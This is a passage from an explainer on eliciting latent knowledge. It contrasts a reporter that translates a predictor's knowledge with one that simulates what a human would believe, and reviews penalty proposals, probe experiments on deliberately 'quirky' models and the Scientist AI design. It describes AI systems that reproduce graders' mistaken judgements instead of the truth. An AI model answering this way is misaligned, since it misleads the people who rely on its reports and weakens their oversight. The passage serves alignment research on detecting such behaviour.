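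The reporter shares those layers, which makes it a parallel explainer. It answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The obvious way to train it is on cases that people can judge, such as clumsy thefts, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they cannot judge.

### Two reporters with the same loss

Training could produce a direct translator, which looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains a diamond. Training could also produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and videos from the predictor and computes what a person would conclude from them.

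| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond gone, empty pedestal on camera | no | no | no |
| Diamond gone, crooked photograph of it in front of the camera | no | no | no |
| Diamond gone, flawless fake on camera | none (people would say yes) | no | yes |

The training labels come from the first three rows. Both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss, however many labels are added from these rows. They differ only in the fourth row, which is the kind of case the reporter is meant for.

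Adding human labels for the fourth row would make things worse. Suppose annotators label 10,000 videos and a fake fools them in 50. The human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, while the direct translator's answers differ from the labels on those 50, so training favours the human simulator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of both results. It defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. If the grader makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system with the best possible score will reproduce the grader's judgements instead of answering honestly. If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that reproduces the grader's judgements instead of answering honestly.

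The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It covers only training methods that treat equally capable systems the same, not those that favor some systems for their internal structure. It shows that the methods it covers can fail, but not how often.

Better-informed labellers help only up to a point. One person could stage a theft, disguise it well enough to fool others, and then write the correct label. That example would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an ideal viewer who thinks of every trick a person could devise. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor may learn some things by gradient descent far more efficiently than any assistant could discover and explain them. People may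 therefore still be unable to recognise some tricks with any reasonable amount of effort.

### Penalties on the human simulator

Since labels can't reliably separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty to the loss, but it is hard to find one that is always smaller for the direct translator. They reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible predictor for which it fails, so a rejected penalty might still work for most real networks.

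A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator over the human simulator only when translating is simpler than simulating a person. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, and that model has a fixed size. The translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but the mapping can grow with the predictor. Suppose simulating a person takes 10 million weights. Translating might take 1 million if the predictor represents solid objects, and 50 million if it represents only atoms. The penalty would favour the translator for the first predictor and the simulator for the second.

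Penalising computation time is more likely to work. The human simulator must work through the human model for each question, whereas the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and this saving may grow as predictors get larger. The penalty fails if the training set requires only easy human inferences, because the simulator's computation time then stays fixed while a large enough predictor makes the translator slower. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a training set with harder problems would reverse this.

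A related penalty increases with how far into the predictor's computation the reporter has to look. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator needs the finished video. Suppose, however, that a thief first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although its fate is still open. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain can stop earlier than the translator, so it has a lower penalty.

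Another proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. This should favour the translator, which fits just one predictor, over the human simulator, which needs only the actions and the videos and so would work with almost any. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and returning nonsense otherwise. This check is easy if the predictor is simple to describe.

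The inconsistency penalty compares a reporter's answers across inputs. If two thefts are nearly identical but only one has a visible tear in the fake picture, a human simulator reports tampering only in that one, which should make people suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that computes answers that look consistent under the checks people can run. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a consistent false story always exists, because otherwise people could determine the truth from the checks alone. Finding that story might also take less computation than translating from a very large predictor. They describe this argument as far from conclusive.

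In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%.

### Experiments on hidden knowledge

To test a reporter, researchers need a network that gives wrong answers in a way they can check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, the model learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned each of eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models.

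The reporter was a probe, a linear classifier on the activations of one layer. Mallen and colleagues trained it on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested it on hard questions in Bob's. Its training labels also fitted two solutions, reporting the true answer and reporting the answer the model was about to give, because these answers were the same for Alice, though they differed for Bob.

The best type of probe scored an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best type therefore recovered about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes on middle layers usually found the true answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.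 Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on familiar questions, so they didn't need Bob's labels.

This is encouraging, but the task is easier than the one in the vault. Fine-tuning had rewarded the models for correct answers in half of the contexts, so training favored representing the truth in a readable form. Bob's errors also followed simple rules, and a linear probe can't do much simulation of its own.

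Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without finding the correct answers. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual patterns. The detector needed no examples of wrong answers, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94.

Other methods use consistency instead of labels. One kind of probe looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. In the same experiments, it recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions. This undermines the main reason for using it, that it can learn from questions nobody can label.

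*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a more successful use of consistency. The language model labels a dataset itself, and an algorithm searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task where people are about 60% accurate, this reached 80% accuracy, as high as using the true labels. But the method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. It could not find the researchers' arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

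Other concepts can be more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested methods that rely on consistency and methods that train on easy labelled questions. In one test, the model had to identify the correct solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. In another test, the model was asked whether political statements were factually correct. All but one kind of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Dividing statements into left and right can be as consistent as dividing them into true and false, so consistency alone doesn't identify the truth.

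Easy labels did help in a test on computer commands, where 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe and the task was to recognise malicious ones. Only a probe trained on a separate, easy dataset scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights, but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Canavan and colleagues could measure all these failures because they had the true labels. In real use nobody has them, so a method could fail in the same way without anyone noticing.

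Results are better when the hidden fact is easy to recognise. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both with methods that don't look inside the model and with methods that read its activations. However, anyone can check a suggested word against the model's descriptions, which is impossible with a flawless fake.

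Two proposals change the model instead of attaching a reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a persona inside the model to report the information the model has. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under several levels of oversight, from worse to better, so that users can later ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. The training data can't include the ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It might extrapolate to the truth, or only to what a very careful person would judge to be true.

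### An Explainer that only proposes

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, in which an Explainer proposes statements in ordinary language that may be relevant to a question, and a Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. The system can then average over the possibilities and show the user the statements it considered. The Explainer has a smaller task than a reporter, which has to give correct answers.

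Suppose the question is whether the diamond is in the vault, given that the camera shows it. The Explainer proposes "someone has replaced the camera's picture". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.2. It gives the diamond a probability of 0.1 of being there if the statement is true and 0.95 if it is false. The answer is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.78

If the Explainer also proposed that a ghost took the diamond, the Predictor would give this explanation almost no probability, so the answer would hardly change.

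This avoids the need for explanation labels. Nobody has to decide which explanation is correct, and the Explainer gets no reward for sounding like a person. During training, the proposed statements have to help the Predictor account for the data. The answer also depends on their probabilities, which makes a rationalisation less likely than with a parallel explainer. (The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer, and this protection is then missing.)

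The Explainer can still cause errors by omission. If it produces no statement about the replaced picture, the Predictor might give the diamond a probability of 0.95. A consistent Predictor would give 0.78 with or without that statement, because averaging over whether a statement is true or false doesn't change a consistent probability. Training penalises inconsistency, but a real network will probably remain somewhat inconsistent, and the choice of statements can then affect its answer.

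Supervising the Predictor becomes the harder problem, because it has to assign probabilities to statements nobody has verified. Its training data separate observations, such as measurements and program outputs, from claims. From the record "a guard wrote that the diamond is safe", the Predictor learns only that the guard wrote this. The Explainer must then propose "the diamond is safe" as a possible explanation, and the Predictor must estimate its probability. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better than separate claims do, because a single fact could account for the guard's note, a visitor's remark and an insurer's report.

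But the Predictor could learn to interpret "the diamond is safe" as "a sensible person would conclude that the diamond is safe". This interpretation could explain the note, the remark and the report equally well. The Predictor would then contain the human simulator.

Bengio and colleagues answer that such a hidden meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions throughout the data, and that the ordinary meaning should compress all this better. This is an argument from simplicity, so the counterexample to the complexity penalty applies here too. If the Predictor's own concepts are very unlike ours, what people would conclude may be simpler to represent than what is true. Direct measurements help to fix the ordinary meaning, but the Predictor still has to generalise from them, as it does from the easy cases in the vault.

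In theory, the training objective prevents a tie because it has only one best solution, the Bayesian posterior. The posterior is the set of probabilities that follow from the data and a prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data). But for a statement that nobody can observe, the posterior may depend heavily on the prior. If two meanings predict the same records, those records can't correct a prior that favours the wrong one.

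Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI, and Ward worked on both papers. The results don't fit this Predictor exactly, because their main theorems concern feedback from a grader, while the Predictor learns from a fixed set of records.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because the network might contain beliefs that it can't express as statements. They argue that their safety case doesn't need a full solution, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors in the Predictor's estimates of danger, and they expect training to produce such a Predictor only rarely. They assume that statements have their ordinary meaning and leave builders to test this, for example by asking a system both whether a claim is true and whether people would make it. The paper specifies what the procedure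 for separating observations from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, so the assumption remains untested for the full design.
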